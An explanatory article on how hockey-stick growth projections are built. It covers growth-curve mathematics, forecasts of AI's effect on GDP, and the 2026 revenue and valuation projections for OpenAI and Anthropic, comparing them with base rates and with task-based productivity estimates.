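# Hockey-Stick Projections of AI-Driven Scientific and Economic Growth: How They Are Built and How Past Technology Forecasts Fared

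## What a hockey-stick projection is and the arithmetic behind it

A hockey-stick projection is a forecast whose curve is flat or rises slowly up to the present, then climbs steeply soon after. Forecasters now draw such curves for the revenue of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, the speed of scientific research and the size of economies. Forecasts of world population, electricity, the internet, genomics and solar power raised similar questions in earlier decades, and most of their outcomes are now clear.

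The term is used in business plans, but the phrase is older. The dictionary site Word Spy traces "hockey-stick curve" to a 1965 plastics publication, which used it to describe how a cushioning material responds to stress. By 1997, people were using it for market forecasts. A man in online commerce told the trade paper *Computer Dealer News* that in 1995 and 1996 everyone "saw the big hockey-stick curve, and jumped into the market". He expected the real spike in 1998.

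Entrepreneurs often draw hockey-stick charts to impress investors, according to *Hockey Stick Projections* by ILPA, an association of investors in private equity funds. Waverly Deutsch, who teaches entrepreneurship, reports in Chicago Booth's *The Elusive Hockey-Stick Sales Curve* that most early-stage plans she sees project revenue of $50 million or more within four or five years. She compared this with survey data on 1,007 American companies founded in 2004. Only 70 of them grew by more than 30% a year for their first three years, and the highest sales in that group were just under $2.5 million. Her sample contains almost no firms with outside equity, which are the most likely to grow explosively (Groupon reached a billion dollars in four years), but she puts the share of all companies that come close to such growth at far below 1%.

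Large companies make hockey-stick projections too. Bradley, Hirt and Smit (2018), in *Strategy to beat the odds*, call the hockey stick the emblem of strategic planning and show the record of one multinational, with its figures disguised. The company planned a sharp rise in profits for 2011, got flat results, and drew a new hockey stick for each of the next four years while profits stayed flat and then slipped. McKinsey's *Hockey stick dreams, hairy back reality* calls the pattern these plans form when plotted together against actual results a "hairy back". Raymond Chen, a veteran Windows developer, writes in Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2025) that the company's finance department calls last year's forecast moved forward by a year a "hockey stick on wheels". His example is the sales forecast for Itanium, a server processor, which kept the same shape in four successive versions and changed only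 in the fifth.

### Projection, scenario and forecast

Outside business, "projection" has a narrower meaning, a calculation of what follows if certain assumptions hold. *Population projections*, a glossary entry from the French policy institute IPP, gives the definition as an if-then statement: if such trends continue, such a population will result. The US Congressional Budget Office's ten-year budget baseline is a projection in this sense, because it assumes that current tax and spending laws generally stay in place, even if Congress may be about to change them (CBO, 2021).

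A scenario is looser than a projection. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, defines it as a plausible description of the future based on a coherent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Forecasts and Projections* (2024), however, treats "forecast" and "projection" as synonyms.

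In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, the demographer Keyfitz (1982) criticized the careful distinction between projections and forecasts. He wrote that official demographers protect themselves by calling their work projections, which leaves users responsible for treating the numbers as forecasts. But anyone who tried to rework the arithmetic found the assumptions vague or missing. Since everybody used the numbers as forecasts, he judged them as forecasts. The same reasoning applies to most hockey-stick projections, whatever they are called.

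The difference between a conditional forecast and an all-things-considered one matters even when an author states the condition. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups for both. The economists' median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, all things considered, and 3.5% on the assumption that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. An all-things-considered forecast should equal the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each scenario. Quoting the 3.5% without its condition would therefore overstate what these economists expect.

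The results of an economic model can be misread in the same way. Under its default settings, GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI, shows world output growing 30% a year by 2035. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he does not predict such growth for the United States over the next ten years. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) cites his remark alongside the model's results. The 30% figure is strictly a projection, but it circulates as a forecast.

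### Three curves that start alike

Several equations produce the hockey-stick shape. In these equations, x is the quantity, x₀ is its starting value, t is time and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes.

**Exponential growth** is growth by a constant percentage:

dx/dt = rx, with the solution x(t) = x₀ exp(rt)

Here r is the growth rate and exp is the exponential function. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r, no matter how large x is. At 10% a year, x doubles every 6.9 years.

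**Hyperbolic growth** has a percentage rate that itself rises with size:

dx/dt = ax^(1+e), with e greater than zero

Dividing by x shows that the growth rate is ax^e, so a bigger x grows proportionally faster. Integrating gives x^(−e) = x₀^(−e) − aet, which rearranges to:

x(t) = x₀ (1 − t/T)^(−1/e), where T = 1 / (e a x₀^e)

At time T the bracket reaches zero and x becomes infinite. This happens because each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before it (half as long, if e is 1), and infinitely many intervals that shrink at this rate add up to a finite time. No real quantity becomes infinite, so T is best read as a date by which the equation must have stopped working.

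**Logistic growth** has a ceiling, K:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), with the solution x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) exp(−rt))

While x is small, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 and x grows almost exponentially. As x rises, each doubling takes longer than the last. The yearly increase peaks when x reaches half the ceiling, and x never doubles again after that point.

In the table, all three curves start at 1 and initially grow about 10% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic curve has e = 0.2, which puts T at year 50.

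| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 30 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 40 | 35.5 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 148.4 | infinite |

After five years the highest and lowest figures are 3% apart, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. By year 30 the hyperbolic curve is almost six times as high as the logistic one. A forecaster in year 5 can't tell from the data which curve is right, so choosing between them requires an argument about what causes the growth.

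On an ordinary axis, any exponential curve looks like a hockey stick, and the bend always seems to come near the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor, the same curve is a straight line. A chart of steady 10% growth can therefore look dramatic even though the growth rate stays the same. To forecast a curve that bends upward on a logarithmic axis is a much stronger claim, because it means the growth rate itself will rise. The most ambitious AI forecasts for the economy are of this kind.

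### Measuring an economy's growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Real GDP strips out inflation, and GDP per capita divides by population. Growth comes partly from more workers and more machines, and partly from using them better. Economists measure the last part as total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital. They cannot observe it directly, so they compute it as a remainder. The standard formula is:

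Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income (roughly a third) and A is TFP. TFP growth equals output growth minus α times capital growth minus (1 − α) times labour growth. If output grows by 2.5%, capital by 3% and labour by 0.6%, TFP grows by 2.5 − 1.0 − 0.4 = 1.1%.

Higher TFP makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital. In the long run, output per worker rises by 1 / (1 − α) times the TFP gain, or 1.5 times if α is one third. A TFP forecast therefore differs from a GDP forecast, though headline writers often confuse the two.

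General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, raise productivity throughout the economy. Most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say AI appears to have all three characteristics, but they find that its effect on aggregate US productivity has been small so far.

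The long-run effect of such a technology on growth depends on whether it makes the economy larger once (a level effect) or makes it grow faster permanently (a growth effect). Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek offered a worked example in 2023, which Cunningham summarises. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work accounts for 60% of the economy, output rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, which is a level effect. If those workers also speed up innovation, adding one percentage point to growth every year from then on, that is a growth effect. With baseline productivity growth of 1.5% a year, the economy would be about a third larger after 20 years. The level effect lifts that to nearly 60%, and both effects together almost double output. The growth effect starts out smaller than the level effect, but it exceeds the 18% gain after about 17 years and keeps growing.

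Over a short period, a one-time rise in the level of output looks the same as a lasting rise in its growth rate. An 18% level effect that arrives over ten years adds about 1.7 points to annual growth for those ten years and then stops, so a forecast of "1.7 points a year for a decade" is consistent with either. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) presents one-time jumps as the historical norm, citing the Industrial Revolution, electrification and computers. The Industrial Revolution fits that pattern poorly, because growth in the countries it reached never returned to the near-zero rates that came before.

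It is also hard to tell from growth rates alone how far apart their effects will be. An economy that grows at rate g for n years multiplies by (1 + g)^n. Over 15 years, 2% a year makes it 1.35 times as large, 4.7% doubles it, 16.6% multiplies it by ten and 30% multiplies it by about 51. Conversely, a claim about doublings implies a growth rate only if it gives a period. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who advised people to account for "economic doublings" in their picture of the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as one doubling a year, or 100% growth. Two doublings over the decade would need only 15% a year.

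"Explosive growth" is also used loosely. Strictly, it means growth whose rate keeps rising, as on the hyperbolic curve, but writers also use it for any very high rate, often 30% a year or more. A report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses 20–30% annual growth in world output, roughly ten times the current pace. An economy that settled at 30% a year would be growing exponentially again, doubling about every two years and eight months.

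### The spread of AI growth forecasts

Cunningham collected 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, mostly over about a decade. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. If ordinary growth is 2% a year, the economy after ten years would be 1.23 times its present size under the lowest estimate, barely different from no AI effect, and 16 times under the highest.

Twelve of the 14 estimates are below three points. The other two, 18 and 30, come from models in which AI eventually takes over all human work. The figures are not strictly comparable. Some refer to TFP, some to output per worker and some to GDP, and they cover the United States, Europe or the whole world. The two highest are also total growth rates rather than additions to a baseline. Correcting for these differences would change individual estimates but would not come close to closing the gap between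 the two highest and the rest.

People who work on AI tend to forecast growth near the top of the range. Moll and Imas cite a forecast of 10–15% a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4–5% a year, which would still double an economy in 14 to 18 years.

Forecasters disagree about whether AI can do hard, context-dependent tasks as well as easy ones, whether institutions will let it be useful quickly, and whether it can automate the discovery of new ideas. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes more of the disagreement to assumptions about the technology itself, since the high estimates assume an AI with general human abilities and most economists' estimates do not. That fairly describes the published models, but Karger and colleagues gave every respondent the same scenarios for the technology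 and found that most expert disagreement about the long run remained. It came mainly from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a stated quantity, a date and a baseline to beat. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* described a bet that has the quantity and the date. The bet is on whether real US GDP per capita will rise by at least 15% in one year, measured from its prior peak, by the end of 2033. Measuring from the prior peak keeps a mere rebound from a deep recession from counting. The economist Arnold Kling interpreted the odds as four to one against, which is a probability of 20%.

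The baseline is usually a forecast that things will go on much as before. Comparing a projection with it avoids giving credit for an easy prediction. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists forecast growth of 2.5%, while government agencies and private forecasters typically forecast 2.0% over the medium run. If growth turns out to be 2.2%, the economists will have been right that it would exceed the usual forecast, but they will have missed by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the baseline. Their forecast will be more accurate than the baseline only if growth exceeds 2.25%.

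The date of the bend is the most important part of a hockey-stick projection. Before the bend, the forecast and its baseline are nearly the same, so several years of accurate predictions are no evidence that the steep part will follow. If forecasters postpone the bend by a year at each revision, the latest version is never shown to be wrong. The only remedy is to keep the original forecast and check it when its date arrives. According to McKinsey, few companies do this with their long-range plans.

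## Revenue projections for OpenAI and Anthropic

Company revenue is the easiest quantity in AI forecasts to check, because firms count it every month and listed firms must publish accounts. Two projections from autumn 2026 are especially steep. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time that November. Analysts at Goldman Sachs, one of the banks leading the sale, expected Anthropic's revenue to reach about $685 billion by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, projected revenue of $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030. The *Financial Times* obtained those figures from a company presentation (summarised in 鲍, 2026, *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*).

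Neither projection is a public document. Goldman briefed potential investors orally, according to *高盛为Anthropic IPO强力背书* (鲍, 2026), and declined to comment when Bloomberg reported the numbers. Anthropic's actual results are in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with US regulators on October 26. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to a report on the filing, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

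The table shows Goldman's revenue projections for Anthropic as given in 凤凰网's *高盛预计Anthropic 2030年营收超6000亿美元，五年增长逾130倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of the British and American reports. The last column divides Anthropic's total value at the IPO price by each year's revenue. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts that value at about $1.5 trillion.

| Year | Revenue, $ billion | Growth per year | Sale value as a multiple of revenue |
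|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 4.6 | | 326 |
| 2026 | 52 | 1,030% | 29 |
| 2027 | 136 | 162% | 11 |
| 2029 | 442 | 80% (two-year average) | 3.4 |
| 2030 | 685 | 55% | 2.2 |

From 2026 to 2030, Goldman's figures imply average growth of 90% a year. OpenAI's imply 77%.

### Run rate, gross revenue and net revenue

A projection usually starts from a run rate. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes. If usage-based sales were $5 billion over 28 days and subscriptions were $1 billion a month, the run rate would be $65 billion + $12 billion = $77 billion.

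When sales are growing, the run rate at the end of a year exceeds the year's revenue because sales were lower in the earlier months. If sales grow at a steady percentage rate and multiply by G over the year, revenue equals the year-end run rate times (1 − 1/G) / ln G. Revenue is then 61% of the year-end run rate for a company whose sales triple and 40% for one whose sales grow ninefold. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, but its revenue was 51% of the year-end run rate rather than 40% because growth was faster in the first half of the year. OpenAI expects a run rate of at least $70 billion at the end of 2026 but revenue of only about $35 billion for the year, according to *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏* (董, 2026).

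A run rate also doesn't guarantee future sales. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes calls the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". The finance professor Aswath Damodaran, whom 董 cites, compares fixating on run rates to studying a kindergartner's report card.

OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud companies differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models to their own customers and keep part of the price. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records the gross amount, $100, as revenue and the $20 as a cost. OpenAI would record only the net amount, $80. Profit is the same under both methods, but revenue is 25% higher under Anthropic's. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so the method significantly affects its total.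 Damodaran considers either method acceptable if a company uses it consistently.

This difference contributed to public confusion about OpenAI's revenue. On September 29, Mills reported in Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the company's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the *Financial Times* put the September figure at almost $50 billion. Technology shares fell that day, partly because of the lower figure.

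*OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) collects conflicting explanations for the $70 billion figure. The *Financial Times* attributed it to investors who were trying to put OpenAI on the same basis as Anthropic. The Information, a technology news site, traced it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the higher figure. If the run rate was $50 billion after growing 70%, it was about $29 billion in June. But adding 70% to the $40 billion that news outlets had reported for mid-August gives $68 billion. An investor who used the wrong starting month would therefore have arrived at a number close to $70 billion, though none of the reports confirms this.

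The August figure was also flawed, because it included income from Microsoft's sales that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. If such an error makes the starting figure 40% too high and the growth rates stay the same, the revenue projected for 2030 is also 40% too high.

### Growth, its decay and the size of the market

The forecaster then chooses a growth rate and how quickly it falls. Goldman's rate falls from 162% in 2027 to 55% in 2030, but the annual increase in revenue grows from $84 billion to $243 billion, so the final year accounts for 38% of the growth after 2026. If revenue ran one year behind the projection, 2030 revenue would be $442 billion, 35% lower than projected. If growth averaged 80% a year instead of 90%, 2030 revenue would be about $546 billion.

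By contrast, Anthropic is almost certain to meet Goldman's figure for 2026. It had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so it needs another $18.8 billion in the fourth quarter. Its annual run rate in October was $81 billion, or about $20 billion a quarter, so it can reach the figure without further sales growth.

OpenAI's presentation gives total revenue of about $840 billion for 2026 through 2030. Steady growth of 77% a year between the 2026 and 2030 figures would give only $760 billion, so OpenAI must expect growth to be fastest early on. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* reports a newer projection, but it calls its figures unverified and does not specify whether the $105 billion is revenue for 2027 or a run rate. Revenue of $105 billion would be almost three times the 2026 projection, while a run rate of $105 billion at the end of 2027 would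 be only 50% above the $70 billion run rate that OpenAI expects a year earlier.

Market size should limit revenue growth, like the ceiling in a logistic curve. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, cites the research group Exponential View's estimate that the whole generative AI market is worth nearly $200 billion a year. The two projections for 2030 add up to more than $1 trillion, five times as much. 鲍 writes that supporters of Goldman's forecast expect AI to take over a wide range of professional work, starting with software, then drug development, law and accounting.

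A forecaster can make this ceiling almost as high as they like by defining the market broadly. *Anthropic Expects Mind-Blowing $200 Billion Revenue in 2028 as IPO Looms* (Duprey, 2026) reports that SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, used a market of $28.5 trillion to support its share sale in June 2026. Counting customers is a better check. Goldman expects $586 billion of Anthropic's 2030 revenue to come from businesses. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has 11,900 business customers that pay more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. If the same number of customers supplied all of the $586 billion, they would have to pay an average of $49 million each that year. To meet the projection, Anthropic would therefore need far more large customers, or customers who spend on AI as they now spend on staff.

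### From revenue to a valuation

Investors pay for the cash a company will eventually be able to hand over, not for its revenue. Free cash flow is what remains after operating costs, taxes and investment. Because investors could earn a return elsewhere, they discount later cash more heavily:

V = F₁/(1 + r) + F₂/(1 + r)² + … + Fₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + TV/(1 + r)ⁿ, where TV = Fₙ(1 + g)/(r − g)

V is the value today, F₁ to Fₙ are the yearly free cash flows and r is the return investors require. TV, the terminal value, is the value of all free cash flows after year n, assuming they grow at rate g forever.

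Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, ran this calculation backwards from the $965 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic in May 2026. With r at 12% and g at 3%, he found that the company would need free cash flow of $120–135 billion in 2030 to be worth that much. For example, free cash flow of $130 billion gives a terminal value of 130 × 1.03 / 0.09 = $1,488 billion, which four years of discounting at 12% reduces to about $945 billion.

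He then calculated the revenue needed to produce that cash. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, which for an AI company are mostly computing. Rolfes assumed a gross margin of 40–50%, which he thought would let a mature company keep 30–35% of its revenue as free cash flow. On these assumptions, revenue would have to reach $345–450 billion in 2030, growing 62–73% a year from a run rate of $50 billion. Rolfes says no software company has sustained such growth at this size.

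Goldman projects much more revenue than that and much less cash. It forecasts an outflow of $65.7 billion in 2027 and no positive year until 2030, when free cash flow reaches $33.6 billion. Discounted at 12%, the cash flows up to 2030 reduce Anthropic's value, so later cash flows have to be worth more than the full $1.5 trillion.

If the $33.6 billion in free cash flow then grew at 3% forever, the terminal value would be worth about $244 billion today, a sixth of the sale price. To justify the full price on the same assumptions, free cash flow in 2030 would have to be about $206 billion, or 30% of revenue. Goldman projects 5%. This calculation leaves out the cash Anthropic already holds and its outflows before 2030, which partly cancel. A 3% growth rate is clearly too low for a company that grew 55% the year before. But Goldman also expects computing to cost nearly $400 billion a year by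 2030. To justify the price, even someone who accepts the projection of $685 billion in revenue has to assume that growth stays high in the 2030s and that computing takes a much smaller share of revenue.

Rolfes's scenarios show the same mismatch. His most optimistic scenario puts 2030 revenue at $400–500 billion and values Anthropic at $1.15–1.65 trillion. Goldman's revenue forecast is higher than that, but its cash flow forecast falls within his pessimistic scenario, which values the company at $180–290 billion.

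Bankers often avoid these difficulties by applying a multiple to a single year's revenue. According to Duprey, they used 2028 for Anthropic, although investors usually look at the past year or the next one. Anthropic forecast revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028, so the IPO price valued the company at just under eight times that. The multiple depends on assumptions about margins and later growth, but nobody has to state them. Estimates of the company's value varied widely. The research firm New Constructs put it at as little as $144 billion, while the shares closed 17% above the IPO price on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

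Slower growth would hurt cash flow more than revenue, because much of the computing cost is fixed in advance. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's prospectus and notes that the company can't cancel 70% of them. OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure through 2030, slightly more than the revenue it projects for the period.

### How earlier projections turned out

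Most of the short-range forecasts that can be checked were too low. Anthropic projected revenue of at least $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion. It also projected an operating profit of $559 million, excluding share-based pay. The 19% margin that Nolan reports implies a profit of about $2.2 billion on a similar basis.

In June, Anthropic told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). (Rolfes gives the target date as the end of June.) It reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Companies have good reason to choose targets they expect to beat, so these results are weaker evidence of modest forecasting than they seem.

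Outsiders, who lacked that motive, also underestimated revenue. In June, Rolfes estimated that Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be $35–44 billion. Revenue had almost reached $35 billion by September, and would total $50 billion for the year if the fourth quarter only matched the third.

Anthropic's record on profits is mixed. In the summer of 2025 it told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by Augment, a marketplace for private shares. In the first nine months of 2026 it made an adjusted profit of $4.1 billion, which excludes share-based pay, but had an operating loss of $1.3 billion under standard accounting. Rolfes had also warned that a temporary discount on computing, which ended in July, might have helped raise the second-quarter margin. The adjusted margin then fell from 19% to 11%, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic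 Files Its S-1*, though he attributes the weak quarter to stronger competition and unpopular models.

OpenAI has been closer to its plan. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If sales held their September pace, the fourth quarter would bring in about $12.5 billion, which leaves the $36 billion planned for the year within reach. Between May and September, OpenAI also cut its five-year cash-burn forecast from $305 billion to $278 billion.

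All of these tests cover a few months or a year, while Goldman's 2030 figure depends on customers and uses that mostly don't exist yet.

### Base rates, and companies that have already broken them

Goldman has a financial interest in forecasting high revenue. It is the first underwriter named on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, and underwriters earn their fee only if the shares sell. Michael Parekh, who used to work at Goldman, notes in *AI* (Parekh 2026) that the bank leads the planned share sales of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. The reports omit Goldman's forecast for 2028, but steady growth between its 2027 and 2029 figures would put it at about $245 billion, roughly a quarter above Anthropic's own forecast. A conflict of interest could explain the gap, but Anthropic has also been beating its forecasts recently, which would be a legitimate reason to go higher.

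A base rate, the proportion of comparable companies that achieved something similar, is a useful check on projections from people with shares to sell. In the best-known academic study, a 2003 paper on American companies, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok found that high long-term growth was rare, that earnings growth persisted no more often than expected by chance, and that analysts' forecasts were too optimistic. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin, who has studied base rates, also found that rapid growth becomes rarer as companies get larger.

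Companies that went public by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company set up to buy a private one, offer a closer parallel. They routinely showed investors revenue projections for several years ahead, which companies in ordinary share sales leave out of the prospectus. Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues compared such projections with results and found that most of the companies fell short. But many of them had little revenue when they made their projections, so they are a poor match for a company with $33 billion of revenue in nine months.

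You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already done so. Their combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. Combining the companies' figures removes the effect of Anthropic taking customers from OpenAI, but it mixes gross and net revenue, and OpenAI's August figure included the lost Microsoft income. Neither flaw is nearly large enough to account for the growth.

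This is a strong argument against applying the averages mechanically. It is weaker support for the 2030 projections, because a company that grew unusually fast at $10 billion would have to do so again at $100 billion and at $400 billion. You and Bye give two possible explanations for the recent surge. In one, AI coding agents became widely useful in late 2025 and set off a single burst of adoption, much as ChatGPT did when OpenAI's run rate jumped more than tenfold to $1 billion in 2023 and then grew threefold the next year. In the other, each improvement in the models opens a new market, so growth lasts as long as progress does. They also calculate that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast, since either growth slows before then or AI will have reshaped the whole economy.

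Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from more than 100% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. Growth of 45% every quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Goldman projects that revenue will grow 2.6-fold in 2027, to $136 billion. If the run rate stayed at October's $81 billion throughout 2027, revenue would be 60% of that projection.

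## Estimates of AI's effect on GDP built up from tasks

To estimate how much more an economy can produce with AI, economists usually divide work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or answering a complaint. They estimate how much AI cuts the cost of each task and add up the savings. Forecasters using this method have estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and about 2 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

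### One formula, two answers

The economist Daron Acemoglu set out the usual formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of total cost

Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting, justifies the multiplication. When an activity becomes cheaper, TFP rises by the percentage saving times the activity's share of the economy. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of all costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources, so TFP is 0.2% higher. People will also buy more bookkeeping at the lower price, but for a small change in an efficient economy this adds almost nothing to the gain. The formula includes labour's share because wages are only part of a task's cost. If wages are 57% of the cost, cutting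 the wage bill by 27% cuts the total cost by 15%.

Acemoglu's inputs give a TFP gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. This is the lowest of the 14 estimates that Cunningham collected. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 points a year. The table moves from Acemoglu's result to theirs by changing one input at a time, with labour's share held at the 57% that Aghion and Bunel use. (MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists Acemoglu's own figure as 53.5%, which makes his ten-year gain 0.66%.)

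| Calculation | Exposed | Worth automating | Labour cost saving | TFP gain, ten years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Higher exposure | **60%** | 23% | 27% | 2.1% | 0.21 |
| More tasks worth automating | 60% | **50%** | 27% | 4.6% | 0.46 |
| Larger saving per task | 60% | 50% | **40%** | 6.8% | 0.68 |

The change in exposure matters most and has the weakest support. Acemoglu's 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated tasks by whether a language model could greatly reduce the time they take. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that work requires. The 60% is also a share of tasks rather than of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the two shares are similar.

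There is a better case for raising the share of tasks worth automating. Acemoglu's figure of 23% comes from research by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, and it describes what American firms would find profitable at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, the share reaches about 50% within ten years, and if they fall by 50% a year, it reaches about 80%. Recent progress has been closer to the faster rate. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year. Raising the share to 80% and keeping Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged would give 0.25 points a year.

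The saving per task comes from a few studies. Acemoglu averaged a 14% gain among customer service workers and a 40% gain in professional writing to get 27%. He left out a study of programmers, which found a 56% gain, because its task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it and used a customer service gain of about 25%, the level reached after the first months. The average of 56%, 40% and 25% is their 40% estimate.

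Aghion and Bunel treat a rise in productivity as an equal cut in cost, which overstates the saving when a study measured output per hour. Someone who produces 40% more per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by only 29%. If all the gains were measured as output per hour, their estimate would fall from 0.68 to 0.49 percentage points a year. Their full range runs from 0.07 points, with every input at its lowest value, to 1.24 points, with every input at its highest.

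### From an experiment to an economy

Experiments measure how AI affects people's work on tasks that researchers choose. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes each. He randomly assigned each person to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. Expert graders scored the results, and good work earned double pay.

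AI raised total earnings per minute by 146%, with about half the gain coming from speed and half from quality. But the gain depended heavily on the task. AI added $1.58 a minute when people were analysing or writing. When they had to go through several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI added $0.34, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An average from writing tasks would therefore have badly overstated the gain on the multi-step tasks. Participants had only a chat window with few tools, so the result is weak evidence about current AI agents, which can operate the software themselves.

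The experiment also suggests that results from AI-assisted work are a poor guide to the effects of automation. Newer models produced better work on their own than older ones did, but people using the newer models did not hand in better work than people using the older ones. A forecast based on the assisted results would miss whatever firms gain by letting the model do the whole task.

Even a reliable result for one task may not carry over to a whole firm. If a lawyer drafts contracts twice as fast but clients take as long as before to approve them, the firm may complete no more deals. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) said that gains on tasks do not automatically show up in firms' productivity or in wages, because adoption is uneven and firms must make other investments to benefit. With earlier technologies, including electricity, these wider gains took a long time to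 appear.

*Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, also accounts for links between industries. It combines these with task-level gains and likely adoption rates, and estimates that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, extend the approach to 65 American industries and find a gain of up to 0.9 points. Knowledge-intensive services gain most and manual work least. As knowledge-intensive services get cheaper, manual work takes up a larger share of total spending, which slows overall growth, but they find that this effect is small.

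Other omissions make the standard formula too pessimistic. It leaves out new products and any acceleration of research, and it usually treats AI's abilities as fixed. In Merali's experiment, each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by a further 8%. Adding continued progress to Acemoglu's framework gave him a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, almost 30 times Acemoglu's figure. His estimate assumes that running the models stays cheap and that each of the ten years of progress will help as much as recent years did.

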